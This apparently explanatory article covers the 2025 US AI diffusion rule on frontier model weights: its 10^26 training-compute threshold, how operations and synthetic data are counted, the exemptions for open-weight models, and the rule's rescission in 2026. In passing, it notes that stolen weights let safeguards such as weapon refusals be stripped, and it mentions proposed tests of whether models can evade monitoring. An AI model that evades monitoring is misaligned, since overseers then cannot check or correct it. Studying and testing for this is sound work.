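# US export controls on frontier AI model weights: the 2025 AI diffusion rule and its rescission

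## What the rule was and how export law came to cover a model's weights

The AI diffusion rule was the first US export regulation to require a license for the trained weights of AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule's official title was "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", where "diffusion" means the spread of the technology around the world. The rule also extended existing controls on AI chips to every country and set security conditions for facilities abroad.

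BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency announced that it would withdraw the rule, and it formally did so in November 2026. In June 2026, before the formal withdrawal, Commerce used a different legal tool to restrict two models from the AI company Anthropic for 18 days.

### Weights and training compute

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input and returns text, an image or some other output. Engineers design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, but training sets the numbers the operations use, called the weights. An untrained model produces meaningless outputs. To train it, the developer feeds in large amounts of data, and an optimization algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next outputs score better.

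The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule, defines a model's parameters, or weights, as any values learned in training. These values are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Having everything except the file is much less useful, because architectures are often public and rivals can usually reverse-engineer them with less effort than a new training run would take. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove safeguards the developer built in, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a chemical weapon.

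Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. BIS included a worked example in the rule, using a single-layer model in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs, giving N = I × O weights. To process one data point, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations for one data point and 6ND for a data set of D points.

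Engineers use the same formula as a rough estimate for large language models, where each data point is a token (a word or part of one). Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold above which the rule controlled a model. The official count includes later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a special task, but excludes collecting and cleaning the data.

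Compute appeals to regulators because developers set a compute budget before training, so a company can know in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the statute behind these controls. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the act empowers Commerce to keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them and investigate violations. BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It considers an item "subject to the EAR" if the item is in the United States or is of US origin, wherever it is, and it also includes some items that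 foreigners make abroad. Most of these items need no license, but the exporter has to check whether one is required.

An exporter first classifies an item by finding it on the control list, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The diffusion rule created ECCN 4E091 for model weights; the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Each entry gives the reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a license. The main reason for 4E091 was "regional stability", and BIS applied it to all destinations. Other parts of the regulations add requirements that depend on the recipient or the intended use, so a shipment that needs no license for one company may need one for another company in the same country.

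If a license is required, the exporter checks for a license exception, which allows exports that meet stated conditions without an application. Only one exception covered weights, License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). An exporter that cannot use an exception must apply for a license. BIS starts its review with a stated presumption of approval or denial, or with no presumption, which it calls case-by-case review.

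The starting point for reviewing license applications can matter as much as the license requirement. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still needed a license, but their odds of getting one had changed.

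In law, "export" covers more than shipping physical goods. To illustrate the legal terms, suppose a company in California keeps a model's weights on a server in Oregon.

- **Export.** The company copies the file to a data center in Ireland. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so an upload counts.
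- **Reexport.** The Irish data center sends the file on to Brazil. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, US law follows the item from one foreign country to the next. BIS has a separate term, in-country transfer, for a handover inside one foreign country.
- **Deemed export.** A visiting researcher from Brazil opens the file in the California office. Nothing has left the country, but the law treats the release as an export to the researcher's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
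- **Foreign direct product.** A laboratory in the United Arab Emirates trains its own large model, on chips that fall under US export law. The weights have never been in the United States. Under the diffusion rule they were subject to US law all the same.

Universities and technology companies routinely deal with deemed exports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page, the license requirement does not cover US citizens, permanent residents, people with protected status, or fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. For model weights, the diffusion rule also waived the requirement for employees of companies from the United States or from the 18 allies and partners on its list. The California company could therefore have let its own Brazilian engineers work on the model without a license, but it would have needed one for the visiting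 researcher if that researcher worked for a Brazilian company.

The foreign direct product rule for weights was legally the boldest of the four. Under rules of this type, US law can usually reach what a foreign factory makes if the factory runs on American equipment. BIS applied this idea to data centers, treating the data center as the factory, its controlled chips and servers as "major components" of that factory, and the weights as the product. Since nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and BIS had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology, the rule would have reached much of the frontier training done outside the United States. The rule established only jurisdiction. Whether the laboratory in the Emirates needed a license depended on where it wanted to send the weights and to whom.

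One common way of getting at a model is missing from the list. If someone in Brazil types a question into a chatbot that runs on the Oregon server, no export takes place. The law firm Wiley traces this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. It has also held that a company does not export software by hosting it on a US server for foreigners to use, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. (A rule of November 2026 narrowed this for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.)

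The diffusion rule kept that distinction. It controlled who could hold the file and where, and put no new restrictions on access through apps or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Someone could still ask a frontier model for help with something dangerous, and only the developer's own safeguards could stop the model from providing it.

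### From chips to weights

BIS controlled chips before it controlled model weights. In October 2022 it began requiring licenses to send China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, aiming to keep Chinese military and intelligence services from building advanced AI. In October 2023 it revised the technical limits and added more countries. It also began requiring licenses for exports anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, so that exports to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in an uncontrolled country needed a license too.

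BIS then eased the controls on October 2, 2024, by opening a scheme to approve foreign data center companies in advance. An approved company could receive chips without a separate license for each order, subject to security conditions. On October 24, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, which warned that AI systems without sufficient protections could lead to harm even without malicious intent. A further round of controls in December covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

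BIS had previously been concerned with chips reaching a limited set of destinations, where it thought even small quantities were dangerous. The diffusion rule addressed large quantities going anywhere else. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in various uncontrolled countries. It argued that weights posed an even greater risk, since a thief can copy them and send them anywhere immediately.

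The main argument for controlling weights, which is reasonable but limited, is that chip controls make it harder for a government to train a frontier model but do nothing to stop it from obtaining one that somebody else has trained. Leaked weights are also harder to contain than smuggled chips. A buyer who smuggles in a thousand chips has to smuggle again to get more, but one leaked copy of a model's weights can be copied any number of times, and no later enforcement can recover them all. This is why BIS treated even a single diversion as an extreme risk.

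But this argument holds only if the weights are worth stealing. If an equally good model is available from a foreign developer or as a free download, a license requirement only burdens the companies that obey it. BIS accepted this and did not control smaller models, because their weights were already stored around the world and comparable foreign models were available. It expected the same to become true of increasingly powerful models. The control could therefore only delay the spread of weights, giving the government and developers time to study each new generation of models and prepare safeguards. The length of the delay depends on how quickly others catch up, which the rule did not estimate.

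### The rule's three parts and its aim

BIS described its strategy as having three parts. The first was the new license requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. The second was a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could import. The third was security conditions for foreign sites that would hold such weights or large clusters of chips. The strategy was meant to keep frontier weights out of foreign data centers that could not protect them and to steer the largest clusters toward countries with a low risk of diversion.

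BIS described the rule's purpose more positively, saying the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". This aim came partly from the 2018 act, which makes US technological leadership a national security interest in itself and requires Commerce to keep assessing how its controls affect that leadership. BIS acknowledged that American developers might need to build large clusters and store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A flat ban on exporting weights would have conflicted with the statute, so the rule needed country lists, exceptions and a way for trusted companies to qualify.

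Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that chip and AI executives objected before publication that the rule would stifle development, and that European Union officials feared for their access to chips.

### Dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the diffusion rule as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a regulation into effect before collecting comments. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before publication, but exporters had 120 days from publication to comply. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies could use some of the new exceptions and authorizations in the meantime.

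The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule's obligations. Two days before the compliance date, it announced that it intended to rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Kessler told the agency not to enforce it in the meantime (Reed Smith, 2025). The text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2026, as Pillsbury pointed out that year, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it, though only in part. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed ECCN 4E091 but kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

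| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The diffusion rule takes effect |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it |
| May 15, 2025 | Compliance date for most of the rule |
| January 15, 2026 | Compliance date for three security paragraphs, on data center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting |
| June 12 to 30, 2026 | A Commerce order to Anthropic restricts two of its models under a separate legal power |
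| November 19, 2026 | BIS formally removes the rule, including ECCN 4E091 |

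## Choosing which weights to control: the training-compute threshold

To require licenses for AI models, BIS had to decide which part of a model to control and which models were advanced enough to include. It chose to control the weights and set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. The decision to control weights has held up better than the compute threshold.

### Why the weights

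The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that an adversary that copied a large model's architecture, training code and data still could not use the model without its weights. The adversary could try to train its own weights, but that takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and BIS was already restricting the chips. BIS concluded that if it controlled both chips and weights, the rest would be of little use.

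Weights are also much easier to license than training methods. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights fills a file of 800 gigabytes, and a company can track which servers hold it. A training method may take up only a few pages, or an engineer may remember it after changing jobs.

This reasoning has a gap, because ECCN 4E091 covered model weights but not the methods used to train them. In the preamble, the text explaining the regulation, BIS wrote that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because their developers had made "proprietary algorithmic advances", which got more capability out of the same compute. If that is right, a rival who learns those methods needs fewer chips to train a comparable model.

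### Why compute, and why 10^26

To separate advanced models from the rest, BIS relied on research showing that a model's performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of training data and the compute. Researchers disagree about whether to spend compute on more weights or more data, but BIS found a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance, "given a fixed model architecture". That condition matters because compute is a good guide for comparing models built in the same way, but a poor one for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one.

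BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, and in January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more. A lower threshold would have covered models that were already available abroad, which BIS chose not to control even though it thought some of them had worrying capabilities. Technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, those above the threshold, would make it significantly easier to threaten national security, so BIS did not set it higher. The threshold therefore separated two generations of models as of January 2025, and the argument for it did not require capabilities to change suddenly at 10^26.

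The figure also had a precedent in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. BIS quoted the order's definition of weights but did not adopt the lower threshold, even though one of its own examples of a dangerous model was trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences and could help non-experts design weapons. Such a specialized model can be trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the rule would not have covered it.

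The Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers were using at the time, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A training run that achieves 40% of that rate on 30,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

### What counts as an operation

The heading of ECCN 4E091 covers the parameters of an AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" In the preamble, BIS wrote "or more" in one place and "more than" in several others. The entry is the operative text, so a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations would have needed a license. The discrepancy has no practical effect, because no developer can count 10^26 operations exactly.

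The count covers all of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, as well as later training such as fine-tuning. BIS did not adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although many chips perform 8-bit operations twice as fast.

The count also depends on the operations performed in training, regardless of the size of the weight file. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. A model with 2 trillion weights that uses 400 billion per token has about the same count as an ordinary model with 400 billion weights trained on the same number of tokens.

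Suppose a US company pretrains a closed model with 400 billion weights (N) on 30 trillion tokens (D). By the formula in the rule, this takes

6 × N × D = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

The model is well below the threshold. The company then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. If this takes another 3 × 10^25 operations, the total comes to 1.02 × 10^26 and the weights fall under ECCN 4E091, even though the file is no larger than before.

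If the company kept a copy from before the reinforcement learning, that copy would still be below the threshold, and the company could export it without a license under 4E091. The buyer would then have a model trained with about 70% of the finished model's compute. A buyer who completed the training abroad would cross the threshold, but one who wanted the model for a weapons program would be very unlikely to apply for a license at that point.

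Reinforcement learning also requires computation to generate the attempts the model learns from. Generation takes 2N operations per token, on top of the 6N for learning. If the 3 × 10^25 operations in the example cover only the learning, they correspond to 12.5 trillion tokens of attempts, and generating those takes another 10^25. Under the technical notes to the entry, the total covers "all steps" of training, which seems to include generation. If the model were pretrained on 27 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion, counting generation would put it over the 10^26 threshold, raising the total from about 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26.

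### Synthetic data

Producing synthetic data, such as text that one model writes to train another, is a form of data collection, which the count leaves out. But it can take a lot of compute, and it passes on some of what the first model learned. If this compute were not counted, a developer could train a large model, have it write training text for a smaller one, and report only the smaller model's training.

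BIS dealt with this through a ten percent rule. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations involve unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer must add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train it.

Suppose a smaller closed model has 200 billion weights and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. The 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example generated 6 trillion of those tokens, or a fifth, before its reinforcement learning, and the company never published them.

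| Part of the count | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the smaller model (6 × N × D) | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Generating 6 trillion tokens with the larger model (2 × N × D) | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Training the larger model | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Total for the smaller model | 1.13 × 10^26 |

Neither training run reaches 10^26 operations, but the smaller model reaches that threshold by the official count. Its total would have been 4.1 × 10^25 if an open-weight model had generated the text. The ten percent rule would not have applied if the larger model had generated 2 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion.

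If several closed models supply the data, the developer adds only the largest model's training operations, and no operation counts twice. The rule still has a broad effect on companies that already have a model above the threshold, because any closed model that gets more than a tenth of its training from the first model's unpublished output is also above the threshold, however small it is. Companies often build cheaper versions of their best models in roughly this way.

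An inspector could count the weights in a file, but could not tell from it how many tokens the developer used or which model generated them. BIS would have had to rely on developers' own records. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute behind his company's models have typically been too high, which suggests that outside estimates are a weak check on those records.

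### Efficiency gains against a fixed number

The main technical objection to the threshold is that it stays fixed while developers learn to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 with one-sixth as many operations a year later, and one thirty-sixth as many after two years.

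| Date | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| January 2025, when BIS published the rule | 10^26 |
| January 2026 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| November 2026, when BIS removed it | 3.7 × 10^24 |

By the time BIS removed the rule in November 2026, then, 10^26 operations would have trained a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^27 when the rule came out, so a developer could have matched a model at the original threshold with less than 4% of the compute.

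These figures depend on the assumption of a steady yearly rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his illustration, which uses made-up numbers, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from developers training ever larger models, and a developer that stayed just below a fixed threshold would not get that part. The threshold might then erode more slowly than the table suggests. But even if efficiency improved threefold a year, the figure for November 2026 would be 1.3 × 10^25, about an eighth of the original threshold.

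Better evidence came from Anthropic in December 2026. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as adding that many of the models used "considerably less". It also reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which makes it roughly comparable to the official count. A Claude model below 10^26 by Anthropic's count might still be above it once BIS's rule added the training of a larger model that wrote some of its synthetic data.

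Kaplan's disclosure weakens BIS's reason for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. BIS did not control models below that level because comparable ones were available abroad, which was a fair description of the models that existed in January 2025. But a model that advances the frontier has no foreign equal when it is released. If such a model can be trained with less than 10^26 operations, the threshold misses some of the models BIS wanted to control.

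### Which models of 2026 the line would have caught

Public information gives only a partial answer. Kaplan's statement concerns "most" Claude models, so the most powerful ones could be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from prices and hardware, wrote in a reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 operations for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful class of models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below that threshold.

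These are uncertain guesses. Nesov previously estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 series, three times the threshold, but lowered his estimate after Kaplan's article.

Less evidence is available for other companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations. That would put the largest models at ten times the threshold. But the figure is a round number from an argument about a proposed safety law, and it does not establish whether any particular OpenAI or Google model exceeds the threshold.

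The threshold would most likely have caught the largest flagship models and missed many others close behind them. Even the flagships might not have stayed above it for long. Nesov assumes that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations. If the training methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third, a new model of the same ability would need only about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold.

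### Alternatives to a fixed count

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. This advantage is smaller for an export control than for a law about training, because a company has no weights to export until it has begun training, and BIS could require tests of the finished model before it leaves the country. Advance notice still helps companies with early decisions, such as where to build a training cluster and which foreign researchers may work on the model. A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a test of dangerous abilities, although the ten percent rule shows that some room for dispute remains.

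Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 would last about 15 months longer than one of 10^26. A 10^25 threshold set in January 2025 would have been out of date by the spring of 2026. EconoTimes reports that Sacks objected to a 10^25 cutoff in the proposed safety law for a different reason, saying it would impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge.

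Another option is to measure something closer to ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. To calculate it, a developer takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next, and averages −ln p over a large sample of text. This average is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

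A model's perplexity falls whether its developer uses more compute or uses compute more efficiently, so a limit based on perplexity would not become outdated the way a compute threshold does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

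Kaplan finds loss useful for research but objects to basing a limit on it, in part because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his figures, which use Anthropic's index of capability tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the index scores come from different test setups and the two companies measure loss on different data. The Sonnet comparison is more convincing because all three models come from one developer.

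A limit on loss alone could therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could bring safety risks of its own. BIS's count did include reinforcement learning, but it weighted each operation the same as one in pretraining. It excluded the compute a model uses after training, even though many models can solve harder problems when given more time.

Anthropic would rather combine several kinds of evidence. Radar Digital lists tests of what the finished model can do, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an assessment of how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators allowed inside the laboratories. This evidence would describe a model's risks much better than a count of operations, but it would be harder to turn into an entry on a control list, because an exporter needs to know whether a particular file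 requires a license, and evaluators may disagree. BIS did use benchmarks in one part of the entry, to exclude closed models that are no better than the best published one, but this could only exempt models above 10^26 operations, not extend controls to models below that threshold.

BIS promised to consider better measures than compute, but it gave no date for a review and no test for deciding when the threshold had stopped working. It did commit to reviewing the same rule's limits on chip exports every year.

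## Deciding whether open models count

BIS left open-weight models out of ECCN 4E091, regardless of training compute, because a license requirement makes little sense for a file that anyone can download. It also wrote the entry so that the control on closed models would loosen as open models improved. These provisions are in two notes at the end of the entry, and their wording differs from BIS's explanation in ways that change which models need a license.

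### Published technology in export law

The exclusion follows from the general principle that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats material as "published" once somebody has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Posting a file on a public website is enough. BIS classes model weights as technology, so once a developer posts them this way, the EAR does not restrict their export to any destination, including China.

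A US company with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a license to send the weights to one Brazilian customer, but not to post them for the whole world. This difference, which can look perverse, follows from how licensing works. Officials approve or refuse a particular recipient, and a public file has no particular recipient. They could only decide whether to allow publication at all, and BIS has generally stayed out of that decision.

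Whether a model counts as open also depends on its license. A permissive license, such as the widely used MIT License, lets anyone copy and redistribute a model. If a license allowed downloads but forbade redistribution, the model might not meet the definition and could count as closed, even if thousands of people had downloaded it.

BIS does not have to exempt everything that people publish from export controls. The same section still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. BIS could have added a similar restriction for the published weights of very large models.

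### The 2024 report on open weights

To support its decision, BIS cited a July 30, 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. In the report's *Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet.

NTIA did not recommend restricting open weights, mainly because it thought there was too little evidence about their marginal risk, which is the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It also thought the evidence was too thin to rule out future restrictions. A ban would have made that evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers learn about these models by working with the weights.

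NTIA wanted officials to list specific risks and choose an early indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses for each. For example, for biological weapons, they might track how well models do on relevant laboratory questions, decide in advance what score would worry them, and have a response ready. Closed models would give early warning, since open models tend to gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway".

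The delay between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it matters because the capability may be impossible to withdraw once an open model has it. Restrictions work best before release, but that is also when officials know least about what people will do with a model. Studying closed models first is a sensible way to learn more, but the delay must be long enough for officials to test a model, agree on what the results mean and write a rule. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

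It also doubted that any single number could identify the models that deserve attention. Executive Order 14110 had included "tens of billions of parameters" in its definition of a powerful model. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell outside that definition but did better on several tests than the older Llama 2 70B, which fell inside it. Some tools for designing proteins and DNA have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

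NTIA mentioned export law as one possible basis for future restrictions on open weights. It warned that these restrictions would heavily burden people who use open models, and that their effectiveness would depend on other countries adopting similar ones.

### BIS's judgment of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study the safety of open models and develop defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products, such as translation apps, that need expertise the large AI developers lack. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers. By contrast, the weights of a closed model are useful only to the developer, those who negotiate access and anyone who steals them.

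BIS also thought the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, which limited the risks it had to weigh. This assessment covered the models available in January 2025. BIS said the government would keep watching for heightened risks but did not specify what would make it reconsider.

Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also cites a political reason, the intense backlash against California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal for safety duties on developers of large models. The Trump administration was at least as favorable to open models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, suggested in August 2025 that the government opposed export controls on them. The new administration thus did not object to the diffusion rule's exclusion of open models.

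### How the two notes work

Note 1 exempts published weights. It also exempts models derived from published weights, provided the additional training stays within an allowance. The entry sets this allowance at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the operative text, and its figure makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold.

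Note 2 frees some closed models. Applying it takes three steps:

1. Find the most advanced published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

BIS added that the number should not fall when training methods improve, so that companies could rely on an exemption once they had it. The preamble assigns the judging of open models to the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A company could classify its own model by relying on the two agencies' published opinions or on guidance from BIS. If neither existed, it had to ask BIS for a ruling.

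Suppose matching the best open model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Closed models trained with less than that drop out of the control, so the effective threshold rises by a fifth. The allowance for further training rises as well:

0.25 × (1.2 × 10^26) = 3 × 10^25 operations,

which is more than 2.5 × 10^25 and therefore applies. Suppose also that the open model's developer used inefficient methods and actually spent 1.5 × 10^26.

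| Model | Total training operations | Does ECCN 4E091 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model trained from scratch | 1.1 × 10^26 | No, because of Note 2 |
| Larger closed model trained from scratch | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The open model | 1.5 × 10^26 | No, because it is published |
| Unpublished version of the open model, with 2.8 × 10^25 operations of further training | 1.78 × 10^26 | No, because of Note 1 |
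| Unpublished version of the open model, with 3.2 × 10^25 operations of further training | 1.82 × 10^26 | Yes |

The allowance is generous. BIS described it as covering "a relatively small amount" of additional training, but 2.5 × 10^25 operations would train a model with 400 billion weights on more than 10 trillion tokens, which is far more than adapting a model to a special task requires. The allowance had little practical effect in January 2025, however, because it matters only if the total reaches 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so using the whole allowance on it would have brought the total to only about 6.3 × 10^25.

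The meaning of "Note 2" in Note 1 is also somewhat uncertain, because the entry has a separate list of technical notes, the second of which defines an operation. If BIS meant technical note 2, the allowance would be a quarter of the derived model's own training. The last model in the table would then be exempt from the control, because a quarter of 1.82 × 10^26 is 4.55 × 10^25. The preamble better supports the first reading, since it next explains the exemption for closed models as "Note 2 to the ECCN", but a company with a model in this range would have been wise to ask BIS.

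A larger problem is that Note 2 compares models by training operations, while BIS justified it in terms of capability. BIS reasoned that nobody has an incentive to steal a closed model that is less powerful than one they can download. But BIS also believed that closed developers had secret methods more efficient than the published ones. If those methods were twice as efficient, a developer could use 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a model that would take 2.2 × 10^26 by published methods. Note 2 would exempt this model, even though it would be well ahead of the best open one and worth stealing.

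### DeepSeek-R1

The first test of these provisions came on January 20, 2025, a week after the rule took effect, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model with 671 billion weights that reasons at length before it answers. On several tests of mathematics and reasoning, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best closed models then on the market. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, so closed models were still ahead, but by less than many people in Washington had assumed.

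R1 was also far below the compute threshold. DeepSeek built it from an earlier model, V3, which by the company's account uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula in the rule, training V3 took

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about 3% of 10^26. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively little. R1 would have been outside ECCN 4E091 even if DeepSeek had kept the weights secret.

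R1 would not have loosened the control on closed models either. If an American company had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model no better than R1, that model should have been exempt by BIS's reasoning, because a thief could download R1 instead. But DeepSeek had described its methods publicly, so a developer could match R1 with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The American model would have taken more than 30 times as many, so Note 2 would not have exempted it.

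Note 2 would therefore have had an effect only once open developers produced models that took more than 10^26 operations to match, even with the best published methods. An efficient open model like R1 weakens the case for controlling closed models of similar ability, but the note did not loosen controls in response to such a model. BIS could have fixed this by comparing benchmark scores directly, as the preamble implied it would, though the exemption would then have depended even more on the quality of the benchmarks.

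### Publishing as a way out

A developer could avoid the license requirement by publishing its model's weights. A company that sells access to a closed model would lose revenue by doing this, because competitors could run the same model and charge less. BIS assessed that developers guard their most advanced closed weights. Their commercial incentive to do so is much stronger than any incentive the rule created to publish.

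The incentives are different for a company that makes its money from something other than access to its models. Nvidia, for example, publishes models and sells the chips that run them. The rule would have covered large closed models that a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates trained on controlled chips. Such a laboratory might care more about prestige and foreign users than about selling access, and it might decide to publish its weights if it had to apply for a license for each foreign customer. Publication would be worse for security than a sale to one well-protected customer, because anyone could then obtain the weights.

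BIS could reply that it was free to change the exclusion if this started to happen, but by NTIA's own reasoning, a change made after a dangerous model is public comes too late for that model. A requirement to notify the government before publishing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have given BIS some warning. It would also have placed little burden on developers, since nobody was known to have published such a model.

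*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. This seems right. Officials can restrict the chips needed for training, or the weights while the developer still holds them. After publication, a license requirement would mostly affect people who were never likely to misuse the model.

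The Just Security article goes further and opposes export controls on open models altogether. It argues that such controls would be porous and would disrupt innovation and American influence, so policymakers should assess each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release. For American developers, this is better than trying to keep a public file away from particular countries. It does much less about foreign developers, who can publish models without US government approval.

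### Chinese open models in 2026

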